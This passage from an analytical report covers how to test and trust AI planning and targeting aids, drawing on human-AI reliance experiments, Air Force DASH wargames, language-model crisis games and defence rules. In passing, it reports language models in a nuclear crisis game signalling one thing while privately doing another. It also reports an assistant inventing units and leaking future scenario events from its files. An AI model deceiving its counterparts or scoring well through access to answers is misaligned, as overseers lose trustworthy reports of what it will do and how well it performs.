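Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed 14% of their answers after advice, compared with 23% for the civilians. The paper also reports a second set of rates that are about half as high for both groups, but the ratio is similar. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description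 made almost no difference to the young civilians. Neither group responded significantly differently to the AI and the human analyst.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. The sensitivity to testing supports this, but the lower switching rate is weaker evidence. In the practice rounds the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%, barely better than guessing, so the civilians had more reason to take advice. The design also had as many conditions with wrong advice as with right advice. If those conditions came up equally often, the advice was no better than chance, and a cadet who ignored all of it would have done well, whereas an officer who did the same with a machine that is right 90% of the time would do badly.

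The cadets also scored slightly higher than the civilians on a questionnaire about trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet they changed their answers much less. A headquarters that had only the questionnaire results would have expected the cadets to change their answers more.

### What explanations did to wrong advice

The advisers in the aircraft task did not explain their advice. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were favourable, or answered questions from a law school entrance test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone. Explanations brought no further improvement, because they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

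In terms of the formula, the explanations lowered both c and w, which can still raise accuracy when the machine is accurate. If the machine is right 90% of the time and an explanation lowers both rates by five percentage points, the combined accuracy of the machine and its human reviewer gains 4.5 points from fewer wrong overrules and loses 0.5 from more missed errors. But a headquarters could get the same gain by telling its staff to overrule the machine less often. An explanation is worth providing if it lowers w without lowering c, or raises c without raising w. The explanations that Bansal and colleagues tested did neither.

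Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely think through each explanation and instead adopt a general habit of following the AI or ignoring it. They asked 199 participants to cut the carbohydrates in a meal with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. People accepted wrong suggestions less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy mental effort. But participants rated the most effective designs lowest, so a defence ministry that bought the display its officers preferred might get a less effective one.

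*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions. Combining them helped when people alone were better than the AI, but made the results worse when the AI was better. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

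The AI systems in these experiments are now obsolete, and we can infer little about any particular design from the averages. But the pattern matches what the overruling condition predicts. As machines improve, the AI will outperform the human on more decisions, and on those a reviewer will have to be very good at telling which of the AI's decisions to overrule to add anything.

### Showing the situation as well as the reasons

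A commander can also judge a recommendation by comparing it with the facts that went into it. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared the effects of showing people such facts and giving them an explanation in a simulated Mars landing. Online participants looked at six charts of a probe's planned descent, decided whether to go ahead or abort, saw the AI's advice, and made a final decision. The AI was right 60% of the time and failed in particular kinds of weather. Some participants first saw screens showing weather, position data and angle of entry, and had to judge whether conditions were safe. Others received a one-sentence explanation with the advice, and the rest received both or neither.

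Participants who saw neither the screens nor the explanation made the right final decision about 70% of the time, compared with about 80% for those who saw either or both. Those who saw only the explanation moved towards the AI's answer somewhat more often than those who had seen the conditions on the screens, and were worse at identifying when the AI failed. Knowing when the AI fails would be useful to a commander because it also applies to the next recommendation. Participants who saw neither reported slightly higher trust in the AI than the others, despite making the worst decisions, though the difference in trust was not statistically significant.

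With help, people still agreed with the AI in roughly 40% of the cases where it was wrong. Given their overall accuracy of 80%, this implies that they caught about 60% of its errors and wrongly overruled about 7% of its correct answers. The ratio of these two rates is about 9, which is far more than people need to improve on a machine that is 60% accurate, but only enough to break even with one that is 90% accurate. People with this skill would have added 20 percentage points to the accuracy of the Mars computer and nothing to that of the machine at the bridge. The figures are rough, but they show why a large gain with a poor machine doesn't predict a gain with a good one.

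When the AI was wrong, its one-sentence explanation cited charts that were ambiguous or contradicted its advice, so a careful reader could see the mistake. A language model might remove this clue by producing a plausible reason for every recommendation. The experiment took two of its four groups from earlier studies, so people were not assigned to the different kinds of help entirely at random. All the groups had an AI, so the results compare ways of presenting advice and don't measure what people gained from having it.

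Daronnat et al. (2022) ran another online experiment with 180 people, which separated information about what a software agent was doing from information about why. People performed better when told what the agent was doing and trusted it more when told why. Explanations that described the situation also had a more positive effect than explanations that steered people towards a choice. A display at the bridge might therefore show that the machine has counted the luggage and has no report from the village before it gives reasons for crossing.

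### Soldiers who distrusted the machine

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest experimental study with military personnel, found that they relied too little on a machine targeting system. Published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, it reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli personnel. According to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and tested how it affected combat decisions. Yahli Shereshevsky, a legal scholar and one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was widest when many civilians were at risk, and more detailed information removed it. The team found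 no automation bias, the excessive reliance on machines that many legal scholars had expected.

The result is important because it comes from the people who might use such systems and contradicts a common assumption about them. But the study measured approval, and more approvals are an improvement only if the strikes should have gone ahead. Suppose officers approve 80 of 100 machine recommendations without the extra detail and 88 with it. The detail has prevented eight wrong refusals if the additional strikes are all lawful and sound, but it has led officers to accept eight errors if those strikes would all hit civilians by mistake. The approval rate is 88% in both cases. The abstract reports that explainable features led to more thoughtful evaluations, but an officer can think carefully about a recommendation and still accept a wrong one.

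Accounts of the war in Gaza suggest the opposite. *AI at War*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call into Lavender, a system that marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The investigation reported that operators often approved targets in less than 20 seconds, even though the system had an error rate of 10%. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If the reports were right, operators who approved nearly everyone Lavender marked caught almost none of its errors, and about one in ten of the people they approved had been wrongly marked.

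Both findings could be true. The project page, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes an experimental survey with simulated decisions. Survey respondents have time to hesitate over each case. Shereshevsky notes that a traditional process might identify a hundred targets in a year, while an AI system could generate fifty in a day, and an officer who faces fifty a day may behave quite differently. He also stresses that the experiment is a single study with clear limitations, and calls for research on the conditions that increase or reduce reliance.

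### What reading the reasons costs

Explanations take time to read, which a busy commander may not have. In 2025 the simulation company CAE and Dstl, Britain's defence science laboratory, tested a language-model assistant in a simulated defence of a guarded site (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*). Ten CAE employees, none with military experience, directed a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle against threats such as intruders and false alarms. Each person worked with and without the assistant, in a quiet version with five threats and a busy one with fourteen. The assistant suggested the next step in a text window within about ten seconds and gave its reasons if asked.

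| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet: threats investigated | 100% | 96% |
| Quiet: threats resolved | 80% | 76% |
| Busy: threats investigated | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Busy: threats resolved | 42.1% | 41.4% |

Only the drop in investigations in the busy version was statistically significant. Price and colleagues describe performance as comparable overall, but out of fourteen threats, people with the assistant investigated about nine and people without it about twelve. The assistant may have drawn attention away from the simulation. Eye tracking showed that participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant and about a quarter less time watching the simulation. They interacted with it fairly little, averaging about four yes-or-no answers to its prompts, such as whether they wanted a detailed explanation, and roughly one specific question per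 session.

The research team found most of the suggestions credible, but some were false. The assistant placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where there is water, and confirmed that extra armed units were available when there was only one. It also had access to the scenario files and sometimes revealed threats that had not yet appeared. Trials of this kind should keep future events out of the assistant's files, because otherwise a good score may only reflect access to the answers.

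The study tested ten novices on a simple, repetitive task with a crude display, so it can't show how officers would perform with a well-designed display. The assistant also ran on OpenAI models that are now outdated (o1, o1-mini and GPT-4o) and received no data on unit locations. A current model would probably invent fewer resources and give better advice. Users would still have to divide their attention between its text and the map, and better advice would give them more reason to keep reading the text.

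A Modern War Institute commentary argues that human overrides late in an engagement are the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's errors, because time is short and the decision is often irreversible. The commentary reports no experiment, but the busy version of the CAE trial is consistent with its argument. An officer can study a break-even table the day before an operation but may be too busy to consult it when the lead truck reaches the bridge.

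Officers who do take the time may lose the opportunity. Hill and Blair cite a simulated Taiwan crisis, which the Carnegie Endowment ran in 2024, where leaders slowed down and questioned the system. They may have been right to do so, but such a simulation has no known correct answer, so it can't show whether the questions led to better decisions. At the bridge, the value of such questions depends on the time available. The column has two and a half hours of daylight for a two-hour drive, which leaves 30 minutes to spare, and every question uses some of that time.

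### Students, online workers and commanders

Experiments with online workers can show that a way of presenting advice can mislead or help people. If many ordinary readers accept a wrong answer because it comes with a fluent reason, a headquarters should check whether its officers do the same. The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to officers. An online worker judging beer reviews has nothing to lose, no superior waiting for an answer and no knowledge that the AI lacks. At the bridge, the sergeant who knows about a new shortcut could catch an error that online workers would miss.

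An explanation that makes one group trust a machine too much could correct another group's excessive doubt. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiments accepted too much wrong advice when it came with reasons, while the Israeli personnel were reluctant to act on a machine's recommendation in the first place. A supplier's trial with civilians therefore does not show which effect an explanation would have in a brigade headquarters.

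Cadets resemble commanders more closely than online workers do, because they have military training, expect to use such systems and will soon be officers. But the West Point group averaged about 23 years old, and only 45% of those invited took part. The civilians also differed from the cadets in ways besides training. They came from several countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used a language model, and 43% were men, compared with 72% of the cadets. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove military education caused the difference in results.

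Experienced commanders may read explanations differently from either group. If Klein is right that they recognise a situation and settle on an action almost at once, they will usually have an opinion before they see the machine's reasons. Committing first, without being made to, could protect them from automation bias but make them quick to dismiss a good recommendation. This is a guess, because neither the cadets nor the Israeli personnel took part in a test of whether explanations made their decisions more accurate.

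Short tasks also leave out fatigue, fear and habit. People made ten decisions in both the Mars experiment and the aircraft task, with no time limit in the first and a few seconds per decision in the second. Neither resembles the eighteenth hour of an operation in which the machine has been right all day. An afternoon's trial also can't observe the habits that officers develop over months, which matter too.

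### A trial for the column's officers

A headquarters can run its own test with serving officers and cases whose answers it knows. Some officers should decide without the machine, some should see only its recommendation, and some should see the recommendation with its reasons. The machine should also be scored alone on the same cases. The difference in scores between the officers who saw only the recommendation and those who also saw the reasons is the effect of the explanation. Comparing both groups with the unaided officers and with the machine shows whether the officers or the machine should have decided alone.

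Accuracy alone can make explanations look more helpful than they are. Suppose officers who see only the recommendation catch 60% of the machine's errors and wrongly overrule 10% of its correct answers, while officers who also see the reasons catch 50% and wrongly overrule 4%. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the reasons raise accuracy from 87% to 91.4%. But at the bridge, an officer's review saves about 13 minutes on average in both cases, because officers who see the reasons miss more armed groups, and each one missed delays the column by five hours. With the reasons, the column also drives into half of the armed groups instead of two-fifths.

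Machine errors are scarce in such a trial. To distinguish a catch rate of 60% from one of 50% with reasonable confidence, each group has to see roughly 400 wrong recommendations. If the machine is right 90% of the time, that takes about 4,000 cases per group. Evaluators can reduce this to about 1,000 by planting errors so that four cases in ten are wrong, then put the measured rates into the formula with the machine's real accuracy. But officers who often see bad advice become more suspicious than they would be in the field, so part of the trial should keep the real error rate.

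The experiments suggest that the display could first show the reports about the vehicles and record the commander's choice, as in the designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested. Only after that would it show the recommendation, with a one-line reason such as "Crossing is faster if the chance of evacuees is above 83%". None of the experiments tested a break-even figure like this, so a separate trial should compare it with a longer explanation and with no explanation.

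Half of the sessions should be busy, with radio traffic, fading light and other decisions to make. An eye tracker or an observer should record what the officers stop watching while they read the explanations. The headquarters should also decide beforehand which result would make it remove the explanations from the screen. For the column, that could be any drop in the number of armed groups that officers catch, even if the officers like having the explanations.

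## Testing the machine in exercises and wargames

In a trial with the column's officers, the evaluators know who was in each group of vehicles, so they can mark every decision right or wrong. Larger plans rarely have a known right answer. Armed forces test how well a machine plans in wargames and in exercises, where crews and software work through invented problems. A commander given the score from such a test needs to know how many separate problems it covered, who marked the plans, and how closely the problems resembled the operation ahead.

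### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force held three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Each covered one part of battle management, the job of directing aircraft and supporting forces during a fight. Programmers had about two weeks to build software for that part, with serving battle managers on hand to try it.

DASH 1, held in April, focused on identifying which actions are possible, permissible and desirable towards something on the map, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that four companies and one Air Force team built the software. Battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools, then through similar scenarios with the new software, which cut their average decision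 time to a seventh of what it had been. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate. Since the run with existing tools came first, practice may explain part of the improvement. Having half the crews start with the new software would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

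DASH 2, held in July, focused on choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. This can be slow because one target may need weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence, and a data link between them. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, six companies and a group of Air Force engineers tested their code in 45-minute simulations, often sitting next to the battle managers. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The official release, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that in one case a single correction would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

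DASH 3, held in September, required complete plans. Seven software teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. People and programs received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The operators then had an hour to solve the problems.

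| | DASH 1 | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find the possible actions | Match a weapon to a target | Produce a whole plan |
| Software teams | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Time, people | Not announced | About 16 minutes for 3 options | About 19 minutes |
| Time, software | Team decisions 7 times faster | About 8 seconds for 10 options | Under a minute |
| Quality | Errors on a par with people's | Errors on a par with people's | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |

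The speed figures depend on what one counts. In DASH 2, the software was 120 times faster per batch of options (eight seconds compared with 16 minutes), or 400 times faster per option. John Ohlund, the Air Force colonel in charge, put the figure at 16 times.

### Plans that would not have worked

In September 2025 the press correctly reported that some of the machine plans in DASH 2 were faulty. The reports were based on remarks by Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran the experiments. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he concedes that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example, in which the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. The official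 figures support him, because a tool whose recommendations are 70% valid gets three in ten wrong. The software could still have been as accurate as people, as claimed, since people make mistakes too.

The error in the general's example was an omission, like a map that marks a bridge "passable" without its load limit, whereas "hallucination" usually means that a model has invented something. The omission is harder to spot than an invented unit because the plan looks complete.

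DASH 3 did not show that the developers had solved this problem. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff announced its effects, such as a closed airfield. A program can respond correctly to "airfield closed" without any information about which sensors work through cloud.

Such errors are harder to catch when there are many plans. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. If 30% were faulty, each set would contain 90 bad plans, and an officer would need five hours to check the set at one minute per plan. In practice the software ranked its options, so officers did not have to read past the top few. An evaluator should report how often the first three plans were valid, because that rate may be much higher or lower than the rate for all 300.

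### How much 97% against 48% can tell a commander

The Air Force announced the DASH 3 percentages without giving the scoring rule or the number of plans scored. It called the successful plans "viable and tactically valid". Judging by the faults that officials described in DASH 2, a plan fails if it overlooks something that would stop it from working. This test doesn't rank the plans that pass. At the bridge, the column could carry out all three actions, so a machine could score 100% for viability and still recommend the worst of them every time.

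The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical people. Picking the tool with the best score after the test favours whichever was lucky. Suppose seven tools all produce viable plans 85% of the time and evaluators mark 20 plans from each. The chance that a given tool scores 19 or 20 is about 18%, but the chance that at least one of the seven does is about 74%. A headquarters that bought a tool because of such a score would expect at least 95% of its plans to be viable, when the true rate is 85%. To avoid this, evaluators can choose the best tool on one set of problems and report its score on another. They should also compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew.

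Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the scenario deliberately took operators outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare capabilities. Under time pressure, people forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing. The problems were new to the software too, so the scenario was a fair test of absorbing 20 unfamiliar pages quickly, which headquarters sometimes have to do. But the 48% doesn't measure how well the same people plan the operations they have trained for.

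The operators also worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and performance data, because getting new software approved for the classified ones can take months. The company behind the 97% figure had prepared the briefing for its program by putting all the data into a common form, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written passages, so people did part of the abstraction before the timing began. In an operation, reports arrive late and in many formats, and somebody would have to repeat that work or build software to do it. A fair speed comparison would include the preparation time.

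The Air Force team that led DASH 3 also announced the results and is developing the network that such tools would join. The figures may still be right, but people who want a programme to succeed and can tell which plans came from the machine may mark those plans generously without meaning to. Evaluators could guard against this by putting all plans in the same format, removing the names, and having officers from outside the programme mark them.

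Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist who worked on the experiments, told the Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams will outperform any person or machine working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments and found the opposite on average. The 97% score does not support Frost's claim either, because it measures only the machine's recommendations. A reviewer improves on a tool that is right 97% of the time only if the reviewer is more than 32 times as likely to overrule a wrong plan as a right one. Testing Frost's claim would require a third score, for crews who review the best tool's plans.

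### Joining the tools together

Producing plans is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's scheme for reaching an executable plan. If each step were right 97% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody corrected errors between steps, all 13 would be right only 67% of the time (0.97¹³).

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three tasks of the DASH experiments in a larger experiment called MASH. One program recommended what to do about a target, the next ranked the means of doing it, and a third added the supporting forces, Henley explains in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. A captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking the week before, but completed five or six with the tool. In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way but early trends showed much faster decisions.

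The military participants in MASH served as expert evaluators while the developers sat behind them and changed the software in response. The volume and quality of the plans rose markedly in the second week. This is a good way to build software, but the scores are likely to be higher than they would be on new problems, because the developers have adapted the tool to the exercise and the operators have learned to use it. The headquarters should run the final test on problems the developers have never seen, without the developers in the room.

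The Air Force has since moved towards harder problems. Its July 2026 experiment changed the rules of engagement during the action. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund describes giving people ambiguous problems in which they must decide "when there is no perfect answer". A viability score helps little with such problems, because several plans will pass.

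### A scripted enemy

COA-GPT, a 2024 system that used a language model to plan the TigerClaw battle, shows how much a plan's score depends on the opponent. In each plan, 16 friendly units faced 17 enemy units. The enemy ground units moved to fixed positions guarding three crossings and fired at anything that came within range, while their aircraft flew a fixed patrol. The model received the position of every enemy unit. A plan that scored well had therefore beaten an enemy whose positions were all known and whose plan never changed.

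Goecks and Waytowich also tested whether human advice improved the plans, using the same two pieces of advice each time to keep the comparison consistent. One was to have both friendly aviation units attack the enemy's aviation unit directly. The test measures whether the model can use two specific suggestions, not whether a commander under pressure would think of good ones.

Vincenzo Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, objects to how the system scored its plans. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), he compares its casualty totals with the "body count" that the Pentagon used to measure progress in Vietnam. Units there exaggerated enemy losses to please their superiors, and the count did not measure the enemy's determination. A plan that bypasses the enemy may achieve more than one that destroys every unit, yet score lower. The totals also give every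 loss the same value, so losing a scout counts as much as losing a tank.

The comparison only partly holds. A simulator counts its own casualties accurately, with no one trying to please a superior, but an accurate count of the wrong thing can still mislead. Gallitelli is also right that uncertainty and friction, the many small things that go wrong in war, are largely missing from the simulation. Repeating the battle many times averages out chance but doesn't add enemy deception. He warns of "tactical overfitting", in which a plan suits the simulated world and fails outside it. He still sees value in the simulator's speed and in comparing dozens of plans when a staff usually has time for two or three.

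Richer simulators have not removed the problem. In November 2026, Eliahu Niewood, director of the Air Force department's Studies and Analysis division, said that wargamers don't really know how to incorporate the fog of war, even for their own side. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that he suggested AI versions of individual commanders and operators might help. They would help only if they differed from one another as people do.

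### Language models in crisis games

Two studies from 2024 tested language models that are now old. Rivera and colleagues reported that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarizes the second study as finding that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was worded, and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents.

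The three findings deserve different weight. A machine that is more aggressive than experts in an invented crisis isn't necessarily mistaken, because the experts can be wrong, but a commander would want to know about the difference. Sensitivity to wording is a fault whichever answer is best, because the same facts should lead to the same recommendation. The lack of variety is a fault in any program that plays the enemy, because a staff would face the same behaviour from supposedly different opponents.

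Payne built a longer game in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The options, described in words without numbers, ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate the fog of war, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the affected side was told that it was an accident.

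The models often signalled one thing and did another. None ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats more often provoked escalation than compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare.

Deadlines had the most striking effect. GPT-5.2 lost all three of its games against Claude Sonnet 4 without a deadline and won all three with one. This is suggestive, but six games is a small sample. If GPT-5.2's three wins had fallen at random among the six games, there would have been a one in twenty chance of all three being in the games with deadlines. The scenarios also differed in other ways, and the models were playing national leaders in a contest that one side had to win, a different task from advising a commander. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers a wider range of nuclear choices,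 including arms control and whether to acquire nuclear weapons.

An evaluator can test for a similar effect at the bridge by adding a deadline irrelevant to the choice, such as when the brigade wants its evening report. If the deadline makes the machine accept more danger, a commander who tested it only in a calm setting would not know how it behaves under time pressure.

### In the Moment

Some decisions divide good experts even when they have plenty of time. In 2022, DARPA announced a programme called In the Moment to find out how to build and judge machines for such decisions. It focused on battlefield triage, in which medics who cannot treat everyone at once decide whom to treat first. Experienced medics may disagree about whether to start with the worst injured or those most likely to survive, and no record of past cases can settle that disagreement.

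The programme uses a trusted person's choices as the standard because the cases have no right answer. Researchers look for attributes that explain how people choose, such as how much risk they accept, and measure them by having people decide difficult cases. They then adjust a machine to match a person's attributes and score how closely its choices match that person's. Triage professionals also review decisions without being told whether a person or a machine made them, and say which decision-maker they would delegate to.

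In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Hu and colleagues, who worked on the programme, used 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness and moral desert, the idea that people's conduct affects what they deserve. Instructions alone could shift the choices of several open language models towards a given attribute, so the same model can imitate different kinds of decision-maker, at least on written cases. This does not show that the adjusted models save more lives, and the models used are now obsolete.

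A match on attributes can also hide disagreement. Suppose a trusted officer and a machine would each cross in eight of ten bridge cases. By that measure they accept danger equally often, but if they never refuse in the same case, they disagree in four of the ten. The officer might refuse when children are on the bridge, and the machine when the road is muddy. Evaluators should therefore compare choices case by case as well as overall rates.

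Blind delegation measures trust better than asking people whether they like AI, but trust doesn't show that a decision is correct, since medics might prefer a decision-maker who shares their mistakes. It is most useful for the part of a decision that depends on values, such as how much danger the column's medics should face for the sake of the patients in the town. It can't settle questions of fact, such as who is in the parked vehicles.

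### How many trials are enough

Suppose evaluators agree on what counts as failure, such as recommending a crossing that the bridge can't bear, and the machine passes all 20 problems they give it. This does not show that it is 100% reliable, because a machine that fails occasionally can easily pass 20 times in a row.

If R is the machine's true reliability and the trials are independent, the chance of passing n trials without a failure is Rⁿ. To find the lowest reliability that the result supports at 95% confidence, we set that chance to 5%:

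Rⁿ = 0.05

For 20 trials, R is 0.05 to the power of 1/20, or about 0.86. A machine that is right only 86% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 20 trials, so the evaluators can't rule out a reliability that low. Solving for n gives the number of trials needed to support a given reliability, and a similar calculation covers one failure.

| Reliability to support at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
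|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Evaluators have to set the number of trials in advance. If they keep adding trials after each failure until the result looks good, the table no longer applies.

The missing count in DASH 3 matters for the same reason. A score of 97% could mean 29 viable plans out of 30, which supports a reliability of only about 85%, or 291 out of 300, which supports about 95%.

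Counting each of the 6,000 solutions in DASH 2 as an independent trial would still exaggerate the evidence, because many of them answered the same problem. If a program ignores cloud, all its infrared options for a cloudy target fail together. The effective sample size for judging how it would handle a new problem is closer to 20, and even a perfect result on 20 problems would support a success rate of only 86%.

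### When the war differs from the tests

The arithmetic assumes that the test problems are a random sample of the problems the machine will face. Suppose a machine is always right about undisguised vehicles but right only 60% of the time about disguised ones. It will pass 299 tests without a failure, and a thousand more, if none of them includes a disguise. If 30% of the vehicles it sees in the war are disguised, its reliability will be 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 60% = 88%, well below the 99% that the tests seemed to support.

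The machine's reliability will fall towards 60% as armed groups learn that disguises work. Gallitelli cites an old pattern in naval warfare, that firepower is less effective in battle than in peacetime tests and firing exercises. A planning machine may also perform worse in war than in exercises, with the added problem that its opponents can study it.

In late 2025 the Air Force asked companies for wargames in which AI agents represent every entity and can play one another, people, or both. Such a system could run 299 games overnight, but if the simulator leaves out rain, it will do so in every game, and the result will support a claim only about the simulator.

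Evaluators can reduce the problem by testing each important kind of situation separately. If these are ordinary sightings, disguised vehicles, missing reports, bad weather and conflicting orders, supporting 95% reliability in each would take 59 trials of each without a failure, or 295 in all. A failure on disguised vehicles would then be visible rather than hidden by a good average. The evaluators should also hire people to look for failures on purpose, since they may find kinds of situation that nobody had listed. Their success rate doesn't measure how often the machine fails in ordinary use, so their cases should be counted separately.

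An updated tool similarly needs its own tests. The correction that would have raised one DASH 2 tool from 70% to 90% would also have made it a different program. Old problems are useful for checking that an update has broken nothing, but only new problems can show that it works beyond the cases that prompted it.

### Scoring a plan without a right answer

Most plans contain some parts that evaluators can mark right or wrong, such as whether the bridge can carry the trucks or whether the column has enough fuel for the north road. A plan that fails any of these checks should fail outright, whatever its other merits, because a high average score can hide an impossible step. Evaluators should run these checks first because they take little effort and leave fewer plans for the experts to debate.

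For the rest, a panel of officers can compare plans in pairs without knowing who wrote them. They should see only what the planner knew at the time, so that they don't mark down a reasonable decision to cross because it turned out badly.

The panel's disagreements are part of the result. Suppose six of ten officers would cross and four would send the drone. Two officers picked at random would agree 47% of the time. A machine that recommends crossing would agree with 60% of the officers and one that recommends the drone with 40%, and neither is clearly wrong. If a machine chooses the north road, which no officer chose, someone should read its reasons. A machine that always picks the majority's choice will agree with officers more often than they agree with one another, so a high rate of agreement may show only that the machine is conventional.

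This is a weakness if the best plan is one that most officers would reject, as Sherman rejected Grant's at Vicksburg. Playing the plans out gives unusual ones a chance. Evaluators should test each plan against several opponents, including people who are free to deceive, and report the results against each. Suppose one plan gets the column to the town in 3 hours against a scripted enemy and 11 against a team that uses decoys, while another takes 4 and 6. The averages are 7 hours and 5, which favours the second plan but assumes that decoys are as likely as not. If the chance of decoys is below one in six, the first plan is faster on average. The evaluators should give all four times to the commander, who may know whether anyone in the district has started using decoys.

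## Using the machine and answering for the result

A commander can't learn from good test results whether the rules permit using the machine at the bridge, or who will answer for the crossing if the vehicles hold armed men. Official rules settle part of this, but the strictest ones concern weapons, and software that recommends a road isn't a weapon.

### Rules for weapons and rules for advice

The best-known American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department reissued in January 2023. Its central requirement, as quoted by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive binds the department's staff but sets no standard for a planning tool's advice.

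It is also a policy, which the department can rewrite. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, warned senators that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing people without real human control. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June that stresses human judgement and ultimate human responsibility, while urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Senators also introduced separate bills that month, including the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), but none of these bills is binding unless Congress passes it.

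Rules about weapons leave out much of what a machine can influence. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a Human Rights Watch briefing for UN talks, lists decisions that armed forces now make with AI: whom to target, what force to use, and how to weigh expected harm to civilians. A machine's advice can shape all of these decisions even when a person fires every shot.

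Broader principles do cover advice. One of the Pentagon's five AI principles from 2020 is that AI should be traceable, so that the relevant staff understand it and others can audit its methods and data. NATO's 2021 principles include explainability and traceability. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants people to keep control and judgement in AI-assisted decisions that could seriously affect human life. None of these texts contains a test that a planning tool could clearly fail. The laws of war, however, bind armed forces and apply to an attack whether a person or a machine produced the plan.

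### Britain's directive on dependable AI

Britain has more detailed rules for machine advice. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, expressly covers software that develops courses of action. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

| What the ministry asks of a planning tool | Force |
|---|---|
| Identify the system as AI, and label the documents it helped to produce | Must |
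| State who is responsible and where people exercise control, for each agreed use | Must |
| Define the operating conditions and performance targets, and demonstrate the performance | Must |
| Work out how much each group of users needs to understand | Must |
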